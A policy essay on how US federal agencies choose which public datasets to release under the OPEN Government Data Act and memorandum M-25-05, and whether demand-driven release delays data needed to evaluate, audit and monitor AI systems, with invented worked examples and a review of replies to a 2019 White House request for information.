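# Demand-driven release of public data and the order in which AI capabilities advance

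## How public datasets are chosen for release and how AI developers use them

Governments hold data on weather, health, roads, courts, trade and much else, and many publish part of it for anyone to use. AI developers train and test their systems on this public data, and let finished systems look things up in it. Before a dataset can be published, someone has to find the files, remove personal details, explain what each column means and convert old formats into ones that software can read. An agency with a small data team may get through only a handful of datasets in a year while hundreds wait, so someone has to decide which to release first.

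The order in which agencies release data could matter for AI. If they first prepare the data AI developers ask for, and release the data needed to check AI systems late or never, some AI capabilities may advance before people can measure and supervise them. Whether this happens depends first on how agencies choose what to release.

### Who decides what comes first

A transport agency might have time to prepare only one of three datasets this spring: images from traffic cameras, crash reports about driverless cars, or inspection records for bridges. Under demand-driven provisioning, the agency chooses based on what users request or download. If forty companies have asked for the camera images and two researchers for the crash reports, it releases the images first. Under mandate-driven provisioning, a law or official policy determines the choice, as with the European Union's list of "high-value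 datasets" that public bodies must open up. If a statute named crash reports, the agency would release them first even if nobody had asked for them. Agencies also commonly release whatever is easiest, a practice with no settled name. This agency might choose the bridge records because they are in a tidy spreadsheet with no personal details.

The United States government has mixed these approaches since it opened data.gov, its public data website, in May 2009. That December the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, ordered each agency to choose and publish at least three "high-value" datasets. The Congressional Research Service's *Data.gov* (2026) traces the site's early emphasis on raw files to officials' desire to have software developers build things with them. A 2011 administration report defended what is more or less release by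 convenience, handing data over "in the form agencies already maintain it, as they see fit".

### The route to data.gov

Congress gave the website a legal basis in January 2019 with the Open, Public, Electronic, and Necessary (OPEN) Government Data Act. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) did not issue instructions to agencies until January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when it released *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), a memorandum better known as M-25-05. The Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance* (2025) noted that February that the memorandum remained in effect after the change of president, and agencies still work under it.

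An agency first decides whether it has a "data asset". Congress defined the term loosely, as data elements or datasets "that may be grouped together". OMB narrowed it to structured or semi-structured data with a common theme, such as tables, databases of images, or files in formats like XML. A folder of letters or ordinary reports does not qualify. The Congressional Research Service points out that records the public could obtain on request may be excluded at this step, and each agency has discretion over what is structured enough. This restriction is odd for AI, since language models learn mainly from running text.

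An agency must list every qualifying data asset in its inventory, including data it will never release, except for data on national security systems. Each entry describes the asset, defines its variables and states whether the public may see it. Agencies have 90 days to list a new asset.

Congress borrowed the next test from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Since 1967, FOIA has required federal agencies to release records to anyone who requests them, unless one of nine exemptions applies. According to the Office of Management and Budget, a data asset counts as public if it has already been lawfully released, if a law requires its release, or if the agency would release it in response to a FOIA request, even if nobody has made one. The test determines which assets may be released but gives no guidance on which to release first. Applying it to each asset takes staff time, and an agency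 that skips it ends up listing fewer assets as public.

Officials then weigh the public interest in a data asset against the risks of publishing it. One risk is the "mosaic effect", in which someone combines several datasets that are harmless on their own to identify a person or expose a secret. Officials should publish the data if they are in doubt.

Finally, the agency posts its inventory as a file at a fixed address on its own website. Software at data.gov, which the General Services Administration runs, collects the descriptions into one searchable catalogue. The data normally stays where it was, and the catalogue entry links to it. A new entry therefore usually means that an agency has put something on its own site and described it. The link may be dead, and other datasets are online but have no entry because their descriptions are incomplete. The Congressional Research Service warns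 against treating the site's headline total as a reliable count of available data, and the same caution applies to measuring the supply of public data by counting entries. Agencies can also take data down, because neither the 2019 Act nor the older federal records law requires them to keep it online.

### Where requests come in

Under the U.S. Code, a priority data asset is one "for which disclosure would be in the public interest". The official text on govinfo, the government's publishing site, ties the order of agencies' reviews to "the existing resources available to the agency". Neither criterion has much to do with popularity.

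Through memorandum M-25-05, the Office of Management and Budget requires every agency to write an open data plan that identifies its priority data assets and schedules their review. The plan must include a process for the public to ask the agency to give a particular dataset higher priority and to suggest criteria for setting priorities overall. A named contact collects this input and passes it to the agency's data governance body, a panel of senior officials, which must respond in a timely manner but does not have to agree. Agencies must also publish figures at least once a year on how outsiders use their public data, such as how many times people have accessed each dataset.

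OMB offers ten grounds for putting data on the priority list, and agencies "may apply one or more". Two concern demand. One is a specific need that the public has identified, and the other is heavy use, press interest or frequent FOIA requests. Another ground covers data "used to develop, test, or measure the performance of" an AI system. The rest include service delivery, the agency's core mission and the reproducibility of research, and one covers data already being added to the catalogue. OMB does not rank the grounds, so two agencies with the same data could both follow the memorandum and release it in opposite orders.

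Officials also consider feedback from users when deciding whether a data asset is fit to post. OMB tells them to give particular weight to people who name a specific use, such as news reporting, policy work or research, and explain why it serves the public. A company that wants data to train a commercial model could also seek that weight, but it would have to explain how its use serves the public.

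Agencies may also delay converting an asset into an open format when the cost exceeds the relative benefit. The Congressional Research Service finds nothing in the statute or the memorandum that requires them to document how they made that decision, so an agency can start with the easy files without recording why.

The *DCAT-US v3.0 Schema Implementation Guide* (2026), a handbook from the federal Chief Data Officers Council, includes a ranked list of thirteen reasons that the Social Security Administration drew up to decide which data assets to inventory first. Legal mandates rank first, followed by requests from Congress, requests from the White House, and oversight and audit. FOIA requests rank seventh, research eleventh, and AI development, which includes testing and evaluating AI systems, last. This is one agency's order for cataloguing, not a federal rule, and other agencies may have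 different priorities. The Department of Energy's *DOE 2025 Open Data Plan* (2025) lists the trusted and scalable use of data for AI as one of its goals.

Requests are one input among several, so users only partly determine the order of release on data.gov. Demand has more influence elsewhere in federal law. Since 2016, agencies have had to post records that people frequently request under FOIA, which is a fairly pure form of demand-driven release. But many FOIA requests have been for documents, while data.gov has concentrated on tables and databases, so what people request under FOIA only partly overlaps with what data.gov lists. The Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Federal Data* treats release on an agency's own initiative and release on request as two separate channels. In 2019, the White House also asked the public which federal data AI researchers needed.

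### After the September 2026 deadline

Much of this system is unfinished. OMB gave agencies until September 30, 2026 to complete their inventories, put their data into open formats and consult the public about releases. The technical standard for describing the data became final only in May 2026, according to the *DCAT-US v3.0 Schema Implementation Guide*, which came out on August 21. The Data Foundation, a non-profit, thought it unlikely in its July report *From Card Catalogs to AI* that every agency would meet the deadline, given staff cuts and the late standard, though the Departments of State, Agriculture, and Health and Human Services had begun. Kirsten Dalboe, who chairs the Chief Data Officers Council, said in FedScoop's *A government data policy deadline is nearing* (2026) that "probably, we will never all be done". Data.gov's inventory tool will not support the new standard until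 the winter of 2026/27, according to the site's *DCAT-US 3 Schedule, Maintenance, and Release Plan*.

It is hard to establish how many agencies met the deadline. The law requires OMB to report on compliance every two years, but the Congressional Research Service found that, as of May 2026, OMB had apparently never done so. The nearest substitute is the Data Foundation's check of 24 large agencies, *State of the Evidence Act in 2026* (Hart, Stefanik, Varnell and Ma, 2026). It reviewed the agencies' paperwork as of October 27 and found current open data plans at six. It also found that 12 of 72 senior data, evaluation and statistics posts were vacant.

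An agency's plan must set out its priority assets and its process for public requests. At eighteen of the 24 agencies, outsiders have no current plan to consult to learn how the agency chooses datasets, though an agency without a plan may still have an inventory. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, had already reported in December 2021 that the agencies it selected for review were not meeting all their duties to engage with the public.

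### How a public dataset reaches an AI system

AI developers can use a released dataset in several ways, and the effect of the release depends a good deal on which they choose.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a general-purpose model. The developer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it is good at predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, mostly from the web. A government report on an open website can end up in that collection without anyone requesting it, but will be a tiny part of it. Specialised systems can depend much more on a single dataset. A weather model, for example, may learn almost entirely from one public archive of past conditions and could not exist without it.

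After pretraining, the developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand satellite images with the crop in each field labelled. The model learns the task mainly from the labels, so a dataset without them is of limited use for fine-tuning.

In a reinforcement learning environment, a model attempts a task and a program scores the attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Building an environment requires tasks and a way to grade them, and public records can provide both. For example, a developer can give a model a river's gauge readings through the end of March, ask it to forecast the April readings, and score the forecast against the actual ones.

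Evaluation uses the same materials as training, but the model does not learn from them. Evaluators give the model tasks it has not seen before and score the results. A test can therefore easily become training material. If the questions and answers are on the open web, the next round of pretraining may include them. The model's score then reflects memory as well as ability, a problem researchers call contamination.

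Lastly, a finished model can look data up while it answers a question, through a search engine or a direct connection to a database. This doesn't change the model. It has to find the right table and interpret it, so descriptions matter a great deal for this use. Taka Ariga of the Data Foundation gave FedScoop the example of "CDC", which in government data can mean the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or a calculated date of confinement. He expects the new standard to make federal data much more accessible to chatbots. Data that is documented, machine-readable and structured well enough for AI systems to use directly is called AI-ready data.

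An agency has little control over which of these uses follows a release. The Office of Management and Budget wants public data released under an open licence, with no restrictions on copying or adapting it. Such a licence allows all of these uses, so an agency that releases test questions for evaluators cannot forbid developers to train on them.

### The data needed to check AI systems

Safety-relevant data comes in three kinds. Evaluation data consists of tasks, answers and grading rules for measuring what an AI system can or will do. One example is a collection of flawed computer programs, each with an automatic check of whether the system broke in. Auditing data lets outsiders check how a particular system was built or how it behaves. In 2016, reporters at the newsroom ProPublica used records from a Florida county, obtained through a public-records request, to test for racial bias in a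 program that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Monitoring data comes from systems in use and helps people detect problems. For example, operators of driverless cars file crash reports with the US road-safety regulator.

M-25-05 does not treat these kinds of data equally. OMB put developing, testing and measuring AI systems into one phrase, so evaluation data and training data fall under the same ground for priority, which gives an agency no reason to prefer either. None of the ten grounds mentions audits of AI systems or incident reports, though an agency could include both under public impact or press interest. The Social Security Administration's ranking might even favour them, because it puts records that support government oversight nine places above data for AI development, and an audit of an AI system that an agency runs could reasonably count as oversight. These priorities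 apply only to data that agencies hold. The usage logs of a commercial chatbot are held by the company that runs it, so an agency cannot release them by changing its own priorities.

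## The theoretical case that requests change the order of AI capabilities

A federal agency may give data priority because many people ask for it. An agency that relied mainly on such requests would probably release safety-relevant data late, even if nobody there wanted to. People mostly ask for data they expect to use themselves, so a count of requests leaves out the benefit to everyone else. Safety-relevant data tends to have few users and to protect many people who never use it, so it would attract few requests and be released later. The AI tools that depend on it would also come late, perhaps after the harmful capabilities they could have guarded against.

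No study has followed the whole chain from request to capability. The argument is theoretical, and it works only if several things are true at once.

### What has to be true

The argument depends on people asking for data roughly in proportion to what they themselves would gain. This assumption is only approximately right. Asking takes little effort, so a request from a student with a passing interest can count as much as one from a company with millions at stake, and some researchers and reporters ask on the public's behalf. The assumption holds up better for the people who don't ask. A pedestrian would be safer if someone studied the crash reports on driverless cars, but probably doesn't know that the reports exist.

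The argument applies in full only if the agency also takes requests at face value and simply counts them. An official who sees two requests for crash reports could instead reason that the two researchers represent every road user, and move the reports up the list. The Office of Management and Budget allows for this when it tells agencies to give weight to people who explain how their use serves the public.

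For the argument to hold, safety-relevant data must have few direct users and wide benefits. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, offers a way to tell when this is likely. He describes a "safety loop" that works well when a product quickly and visibly hurts the people who buy it. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in their first year, and rival manufacturers soon learned to build much safer aircraft. The loop works poorly when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread over people who never bought the product. Refrigerators illustrate both cases. Nielsen credits the market with the switch from ammonia, which endangered households, to CFCs. But CFCs damaged the ozone layer, which nobody owns, and the remedy for that came mostly from outside the market.

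By the same logic, a hospital that buys a diagnostic AI system has good reason to ask for records of its mistakes, but a landlord who buys a tenant-screening program has much less reason to ask about the people it wrongly rejected. The tilt should therefore be small where the users of AI suffer from its failures and larger where other people do. Evaluation data fits the argument least well, because developers want good tests for their own purposes and may request them in large numbers. Auditing and monitoring data fit it better. In *Preparing for Launch*, Fist, Burga and Hwang see a similar gap in what AI developers choose to build. They think markets alone may not prioritise AI that replicates scientific studies or investigates treatments nobody can patent.

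A dataset that few people request will wait a long time only if the agency works slowly. If the agency clears its whole list in two months, the last dataset waits two months at most. If it handles three datasets a year, an unpopular dataset can wait indefinitely, because more popular requests keep arriving and are handled first.

Even then, a late dataset delays an AI capability only if a lack of data is holding it back, which researchers call a binding data constraint. If the models aren't good enough yet, or if somebody else is about to supply the same data, the agency's delay has little effect.

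### An invented example: three datasets out of six

Suppose a transport agency can prepare three of the six datasets below this year. The figures are made up. Each request counts as one unit of benefit to the requester, and the next column gives the benefit to everyone else in the same units.

| Dataset | Requests (benefit to requesters) | Benefit to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic camera images | 40 | 10 | 50 |
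| Live positions of buses and trains | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Scans of road surfaces | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Graded driving scenarios for testing self-driving software (evaluation) | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| Decisions of an AI program that picks trucks for inspection (auditing) | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Crash reports about driverless cars (monitoring) | 2 | 60 | 62 |

If the agency follows requests, it releases the camera images, the bus and train positions and the road scans, which are worth 130 units in total. None of them is safety-relevant. If it counts all benefits, it releases the crash reports, the inspection decisions and the camera images, which are worth 167 units in total. Two of those three are safety-relevant. The safety-relevant share of releases is therefore 0% under the request rule and 67% when the agency counts all benefits, so the request rule's tilt is 67 percentage points.

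This result depends heavily on the benefits to others, which are the hardest figures to know. If they were half as large for the three safety-relevant datasets, the totals for those datasets would fall from 38, 55 and 62 to 23, 30 and 32. All three would then rank below the road scans, so an agency that counted every benefit would make the same choice as one that counted requests, and the tilt would be zero.

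The example also assumes that every dataset takes the same amount of work. Crash reports contain free text with names and injuries, so cleaning them might use up two of the three places. The agency would then do best to release the inspection decisions, the camera images and the vehicle positions. One of the three would be safety-relevant, and the tilt would fall to 33 points. Some safety-relevant data is released late because it takes more work to prepare, and a rule that counted all benefits would delay it too.

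Such a rule wouldn't always favour safety either. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* separates risky AI capabilities from generally beneficial ones, such as cancer screening, and from those that help people deal with AI's risks. Data for cancer screening might well deserve to be released before data for monitoring chatbots. An agency that released the screening data first would not be biased if that data did more good.

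### Differential technology development

Suppose the agency does release the crash reports, but a year late. The delay might only be unfortunate, but it becomes dangerous if a harmful capability arrives during that year and the delayed tool would have protected people from it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a much-cited statement of this concern about order in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential. Bans get broken, and with some weapons a single violation is enough to cause disaster. But he thought people could affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, for example, he wanted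 to bring forward vaccines, sensors and diagnostics and to delay biological weapons. He wanted defences in place before many powers could attack, because a technology is very hard to contain once many people share it.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a principle for research policy in *Differential technology development*. They proposed changing the relative timing of technologies, and named safety, defensive and substitute technologies as three kinds worth advancing. Anders Sandberg, one of the co-authors, explains these in his chapter of the same name. A safety technology modifies the risky technology, as carbon capture does with a power plant. Sandberg also puts tools for monitoring compliance in this category. A defensive technology reduces the harm without changing the risky technology. A substitute, such as solar power, does the same job with less risk. Crash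 reports and audit records would mostly help people build safety and defensive technologies.

The group's later version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), argues that the approach is useful only if someone can both anticipate a technology's effects and change its arrival time. It concludes that both are "sometimes viable".

Sandberg expects the approach to work best when the protective technology acts directly on the problem and improves on something that already exists, and less well for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and mixed. That is discouraging for AI as a whole, but less so for a narrow release such as crash reports, where the data bear directly on the problem. Sandberg adds that it is often a good sign if a technology is unglamorous, a description that also fits crash reports.

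Nielsen doubts that people can reliably tell which technologies are protective. President Reagan's planned missile shield looked defensive, but many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely. In 2002, Bostrom himself listed surveillance and superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting. Nielsen suspects that few people would now put superintelligence on that list, though he has come to think it might be needed.

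The same dataset can be used to test for a dangerous AI capability or to improve it. For example, evaluators use programs with security flaws to find out whether an AI system can hack, but those programs could also train a system to hack better. Officials can't tell from the file alone which use will matter more.

### How earlier data could reverse the order

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt apply differential development to AI tools and give data a large role. They want to speed up AI that helps people foresee problems, reach agreements or reduce particular risks. General AI progress sets rough limits on when such a tool becomes possible, but a working tool also needs suitable data, software around the model and willing users. People can prepare these in advance, so the tool can appear as soon as the models are good enough.

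They suggest, for instance, collecting examples of mistakes in reasoning to train AI systems that help people make decisions. Researchers could also save working notes and conversations, since finished papers leave out most of how the work was done, and someone could write benchmarks, or standard tests, for negotiation tools. The authors expect a good measure of success to speed up progress because a computer can use it to grade millions of attempts, as AlphaGo did when it learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and because developers like to compete on a published score.

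An invented timetable shows how a data release could change the order. Let *M* be the month in which general models become good enough for a task, *D* the month in which the data is ready, and *L* the number of months developers then need to build the tool. The tool arrives at the later of two dates:

arrival = max(*M*, *D* + *L*)

Suppose a harmful capability, a new kind of automated fraud, arrives in month 18. Models are good enough to detect it by month 14, but the agency doesn't release its useful records of earlier fraud attempts until month 24. Developers then need two months to build the detection tool, so it arrives in month 26, eight months after the fraud. If the agency releases the records in month 14 instead, the tool arrives in month 16, two months before the fraud starts.

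Now suppose models become good enough only in month 22. The early release still moves the tool's arrival from month 26 to month 22, but the fraud comes first either way. With these numbers, an earlier release reverses the order only if the models are good enough before month 18 and the records are ready before month 16. Otherwise, it can shorten the dangerous period or have no effect.

People may still be protected during the eight months without the tool. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the time between important capability changes with the time people need to assess each change and respond adequately. Changes can come faster than responses without leaving people exposed, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour or developers may hold it back. In the fraud example, banks might already delay unusual transfers. The eight-month gap matters most where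 the tool would be the main defence.

People could also try to delay the fraud until after month 26. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents an economic model of this approach, in which a harmful technology can become safe over time, but more slowly the more widely people use it. Scaling it up slowly gives people time to learn how dangerous it is and to reduce the harm. In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer to speed up the protective tool, because slowing a profitable technology provokes opposition, and if one developer holds back, another may step in. Anybody can speed up a useful tool without waiting for others to agree. An agency that holds the fraud records can act alone in much the same way.

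### What would happen without the release

The eight-month gap might close without the agency's help, because banks will pay someone to collect the records if a fraud detector is worth money. If a company had the records ready in month 15, the tool would arrive in month 17, before the fraud, even if the agency did nothing. An early public release would then gain one month and leave the order unchanged. If the company needed until month 20, the tool would arrive in month 22 without the agency's help. The early release would still reverse the order, but only six of the ten months gained would be additional, since the company would have gained the other four anyway.

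Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt take this objection seriously. They find it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important application forward by decades, and they think the gain might be only weeks or months for the most obviously profitable ones. In the appendices, they describe how an effort can end up making no difference. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. If a charity or government enters an area, private investors may leave, so total effort stays the same. Automation may later make the same work trivial to repeat.

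They reply that the market might take a year or two to adjust, which is longer than the gap in the fraud example. They also recommend work that the market rewards poorly, or that is hard to automate because it needs human input or biological experiments. They think a speed-up of many months or even years may be possible for applications that are less profitable or harder to foresee.

On Forethought's podcast, Vaintrob added that models can often do a task months before anyone turns them into a usable product, because there are more good ideas than people working on them. She said companies neglect customers such as government officials and policymakers because these customers don't spend much on technology. This matters for safety data because regulators are among its most likely users.

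Developers may also not need public data. A carmaker has its own cameras, and a model can write thousands of imitation fraud reports. Such substitutes can work well for teaching a skill, but they work badly when people need a true record of what a particular system did. Imitation crash reports can't show a regulator that one company's cars have begun to brake for no reason. The company may have real records of this, but the regulator would then be relying on the company it wants to check.

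Because of this difference, an agency that follows requests might delay safety tools without doing much to accelerate anything else. If carmakers already have plenty of street images, releasing more will hardly speed up self-driving software, however many companies ask. But if only the agency can supply the crash reports, each month it takes to release them delays the safety tools that need them by a month. To this extent, the common worry that demand-driven release would speed up commercial AI seems weaker than the worry that it would slow down oversight.

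### Whether better general models make the data unnecessary

A deeper objection is that the next general model may not need the special data at all. Developers have repeatedly built specialised systems, only for general ones trained with more computing power to overtake them, a pattern AI researchers call the "bitter lesson". The appendices mention machine translation, where deep learning made earlier generations of tools obsolete. In the fraud timetable, the data would drop out of the formula and the detector would arrive in month 14, when the models became good enough. If this happened with every tool, the order in which agencies release data would not affect the order of capabilities.

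Vaintrob expects later models to erase the advantage of much specialised work, but she thinks a temporary boost could still be valuable if a serious problem arose between model generations. An early forecasting tool might also help people collect data or automate research, and those gains could outlast the tool. She recalled a study by the research group Epoch in which better prompting, fine-tuning and surrounding software were equivalent to a five- to thirtyfold increase in training compute. According to the appendices, a good dataset should remain useful for longer than software written around one particular model.

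General progress has also been uneven across tasks so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls AI capabilities "jagged" because leading systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. This is limited support for releasing data, since a model can fail at a task for many reasons besides a lack of examples. Experiments on training data are better evidence of whether more examples would help.

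Faster general progress can make late data more harmful. Suppose AI systems speed up AI research, so that the fraud arrives in month 12 and models are capable enough to detect it by month 8, both six months earlier than before. The agency's lawyers and data staff work at their old pace, so the records still come out in month 24 and the detector still arrives in month 26. That is now fourteen months after the fraud arrives instead of eight. Even with the early release in month 14, the detector would arrive four months after the fraud.

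*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the possibility that human institutions may not speed up along with AI, and that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure. If measurement is the difficulty, good evaluation data could help more than its small number of users suggests, because it would give researchers, or AI systems doing research, a way to tell whether a safety method had worked.

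These replies leave a fairly narrow case for the theory. The case is strongest for tools that need facts about AI systems in use, and weakest for skills that a better general model would pick up anyway. Each new model can greatly improve a monitoring tool, but the tool still has nothing to monitor if nobody files or publishes incident reports.

### Data that helps both sides

Data released for a safety tool may also speed up the capability it guards against. If criminals' AI systems learned from the fraud records which tricks work, the fraud might arrive in month 15 instead of month 18. With the early release moving the detector up to month 16, the fraud would still come first. The gap would shrink from eight months to one, but banks would lose three months to prepare. If the records brought both the fraud and the detector forward by ten months, the gap would still be eight months. Bostrom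 regarded developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, but banks in this example might disagree, since they would face the same gap ten months sooner.

A broader worry is that any improvement to an AI tool adds to general AI progress and leaves less time to prepare for powerful systems. In their appendices, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt say this effect is likely to be very small for tools peripheral to AI research, such as negotiation tools. The effect could be larger for tools that automate research, because what developers learn in one field may help them automate others. For those tools, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would weigh the benefit of having the tool early against the harm of having less time to prepare.

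This suggests that agencies releasing data should worry more about graded tasks than about crash reports. A crash report is mostly useful to someone studying that car. A large set of difficult, automatically graded problems is close to a ready-made reinforcement learning environment, whatever the agency meant it for. Evaluation data is therefore the kind of safety-relevant data most likely to speed up general capability, and probably also the kind developers request most. An agency that answered such requests could reduce its measured tilt and still do little to change the order of capabilities in favour of safety.

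### What users know that officials do not

One weakness of a rule that counts all public benefits is that somebody has to estimate them. Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him that the work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in the project that produced the stealth bomber. A data officer at a transport agency may well miss the best use of a dataset in the same way.

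People who request data have usually thought of a use for it, and many of them know their field far better than any official does. Some of those uses concern safety. Vaintrob gives the example of testing forecasting tools. Major world events make poor tests because of contamination, so she suggests using dated records of developments in some tiny city that nobody else tracks. Officials would be unlikely to list such records as high-value data, but a forecasting researcher might ask for them.

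Following requests also protects an agency from its own bad guesses. In the transport example, suppose officials believe the figures in the table, but the safety-relevant datasets in fact bring only half as much benefit to others. The officials release the crash reports, the inspection decisions and the camera images, which are actually worth 32, 30 and 50 units, or 112 in all. Following requests would have produced 130. The officials therefore lose 18 units by trusting their estimates when these are wrong, and gain 37 when they are right. If those were the only two possibilities, they would need to be right about a third of the time for their own judgement to do better on average. This threshold is low only because the example assumes large benefits to others. If those benefits were smaller, following requests would often be safer.

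Nielsen sees some appeal in giving up on long-range foresight and responding to problems once they are close, or once people have really good models of them. Requests suit this approach because they can change within weeks of a new need, while an official list may take years to revise. But some protection takes longer to build than requests take to change. By the time people notice a new kind of fraud and ask for records of it, month 18 may already have passed.

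The Ufimtsev story also supports the other side. The American engineers knew that the book was useful to them, and they had no reason to consider how their use of it would harm the Soviet Union. A request is good evidence that somebody can use a dataset, but poor evidence of how that use will affect other people. An agency can learn a little more by asking why people want the data, as federal agencies now should, but it learns nothing from people who don't know that a dataset exists. For example, a transport agency that has never listed its crash reports will get few requests for them.

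## What people asked for when governments invited data requests

Governments sometimes ask the public which data to release, and the replies are the most direct record of demand. If the theory is right, people will mostly ask for data they want to use themselves, and few will ask for records that help others audit or monitor AI systems.

The White House budget office's July 2019 call for data requests is the closest thing to a test, because it was specifically about data for AI. The US Department of Health and Human Services and the city of Toronto have run more general programmes, which are less informative about AI but more informative about how officials prioritise requests.

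### The White House call of July 2019

In February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI, which directed agencies to open up more of their data and models for AI research. On July 10 the Office of Management and Budget published a notice inviting responses, *Identifying Priority Access or Quality Improvements for Federal Data and Models* (2019). In *RFI Released to Improve Federal Data and Models for Artificial Intelligence R&D*, Wright (2019) encouraged computer scientists to reply. The White House also wanted to hear from companies and the general public.

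The budget office sorted its questions by how hard the data was to get. For data that was already public, it asked about technical problems, such as files too big to download. For restricted data, it asked which data people wanted. For closed data, it also asked which agency held the data and whether anyone had tried to open it. In each case, it asked what kinds of AI research and testing would speed up with better access. It also asked which gaps in data most slowed progress.

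The remaining questions were mostly about quality, including what documentation a dataset needs and who should own data produced with federal money. In one, the budget office asked where adapting a trained model to a new task, as in fine-tuning, would help most.

The notice named seven fields as examples, all of them areas in which to apply AI: transport, healthcare, manufacturing, financial services, agriculture, weather forecasting, and national security and defence. People could write about anything else, and the notice did suggest that wider use of federal data could help make AI more transparent, robust and safe. The word "testing" also appears throughout the questions, so people who wanted evaluation data had an obvious place to ask for it, but there was no such place to ask for incident reports or the decision records of an AI system in use.

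The three main questions about access were also about data that people were "seeking to use". A tenant wrongly rejected by a screening program probably wasn't seeking to use any dataset, so they would have had little to write in response.

The budget office asked for replies within 30 days but later extended the deadline. It accepted anonymous replies but warned that it might publish them, and told people to leave out proprietary information. A company therefore had a good reason not to name the dataset it most wanted if doing so would reveal its next product, so the replies are probably incomplete even for commercial demand.

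### What four organisations asked for

The chip maker Intel made the most specific request. It wanted agencies to treat 3,477 datasets on health, healthcare and the life sciences as "most important". Intel expected AI trained on such data to help doctors prevent disease and researchers find treatments, and it noted that it was investing in health businesses. As the theory predicts, the company asked for data in a field where it hoped to make money.

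Intel wanted agencies to favour aggregate data, then anonymised data, and to release data with personal identifiers only in exceptional, well-justified cases. It also wanted patient records to move more easily between hospitals, clearer guidance for the boards that approve medical research, and payments that reward doctors for making data available. In its published account, Intel did not ask for records of how medical AI systems perform in use.

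A list of 3,477 datasets isn't much help to an agency that has to choose a handful to prepare each year. The agency could use Intel's ranking by privacy risk to find the safest datasets, but not the most important ones.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2019) and more than two dozen legal scholars and technical experts replied in support of releasing non-identifying federal data for AI research, development and testing, but strongly cautioned against using data that identified people. EPIC was speaking partly for the people described in the data, who would rarely file a request themselves. A public call can collect objections like this, which would be missed by only counting requests.

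Following EPIC's caution could also mean withholding some safety-relevant data. An audit like ProPublica's, which looked for racial bias in risk scores, needs records about individual defendants. An agency might have to give approved auditors access to these records without publishing them.

In *The Value Proposition for Statistics, as a Discipline and Practice* (2019), the American Statistical Association asked the government to recognise the role of statisticians in AI, put them on the relevant committees and fund their work, but it didn't request any data. It argued that statisticians develop and check methods for making AI predictable, explainable and robust, which is close to evaluation.

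The fourth reply came from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, which mainly proposed a permanent way of collecting requests.

| Reply | What it asked for | Purpose of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 3,477 health-related datasets | Building AI |
| EPIC | Federal data that does not identify people | Building and evaluating AI |
| Center for Data Innovation | A permanent channel for requests | No particular data named |
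| American Statistical Association | A larger role for statisticians | No particular data named |

One of the four organisations asked for specific data, which it wanted for building AI. One expressed general support for data for both building and testing. None asked for data for auditing or monitoring. This classification is based on the purposes the organisations stated, though the data could also serve other purposes.

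Four replies are too few to rule out much. If one in five of all the replies had asked for auditing or monitoring data, a random sample of four would still include none of them about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The sample also isn't random, since all four organisations had staff to write policy comments and a website to post them on. The replies date from 2019, when far fewer people used AI systems than now, so there was less to monitor.

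Two replies to later White House calls fit the same pattern, though they are limited evidence. The Open Source Initiative, which promotes freely usable software, joined the Open Forum for AI in recommending public investment in open datasets for both training and evaluation. They wanted both small and large developers to have good data, and they expected the resulting systems to be more accurate and useful. Their request for evaluation data supports the earlier suspicion that people do ask for it.

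GenAI Collective (2025) surveyed and interviewed people in its network and reported that access to data was the greatest bottleneck to AI innovation. It mainly discussed data for training the most advanced models. The people it asked would benefit from more data, so they had an interest in giving that answer.

### What came of the call

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy gave its own account in *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (February 2020). The passage on federal data describes barriers: awkward formats, poor quality, data that is hard to find, and unresolved questions about privacy, security and intellectual property. It gives neither the number of replies nor a list of the datasets people wanted. It reports that agencies were using the replies in many efforts to make data more available.

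The report's one example is a dataset from the Strategic Highway Research Project. The National Science Foundation and the Federal Highway Administration were studying privacy techniques that would let researchers use it remotely. The report doesn't connect this work to any particular reply, so it could have been under way already, and there is no way to tell how much of it was additional in the sense used in the fraud example.

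The Federal Data Strategy's *2020 Action Plan* set deadlines for agencies. The budget office was to finish identifying barriers by the end of February 2020 and provide technical formats for data inventories by the end of December. Agencies' chief data officers were also to complete a pilot by the end of December showing how to improve access to data useful for AI. The plan describes the pilots as including "mature, high-quality Federal training data assets", which suggests that officials, too, were thinking mainly about building AI. These were target dates, so they don't show whether anyone released a dataset.

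Agencies also had to include data for AI research in their open data plans, but only after the budget office issued guidance on writing them. The office issued that guidance in January 2025, in memorandum M-25-05. After a request made in August 2019, more than five years could therefore pass before the agency had to publish a plan that might mention it.

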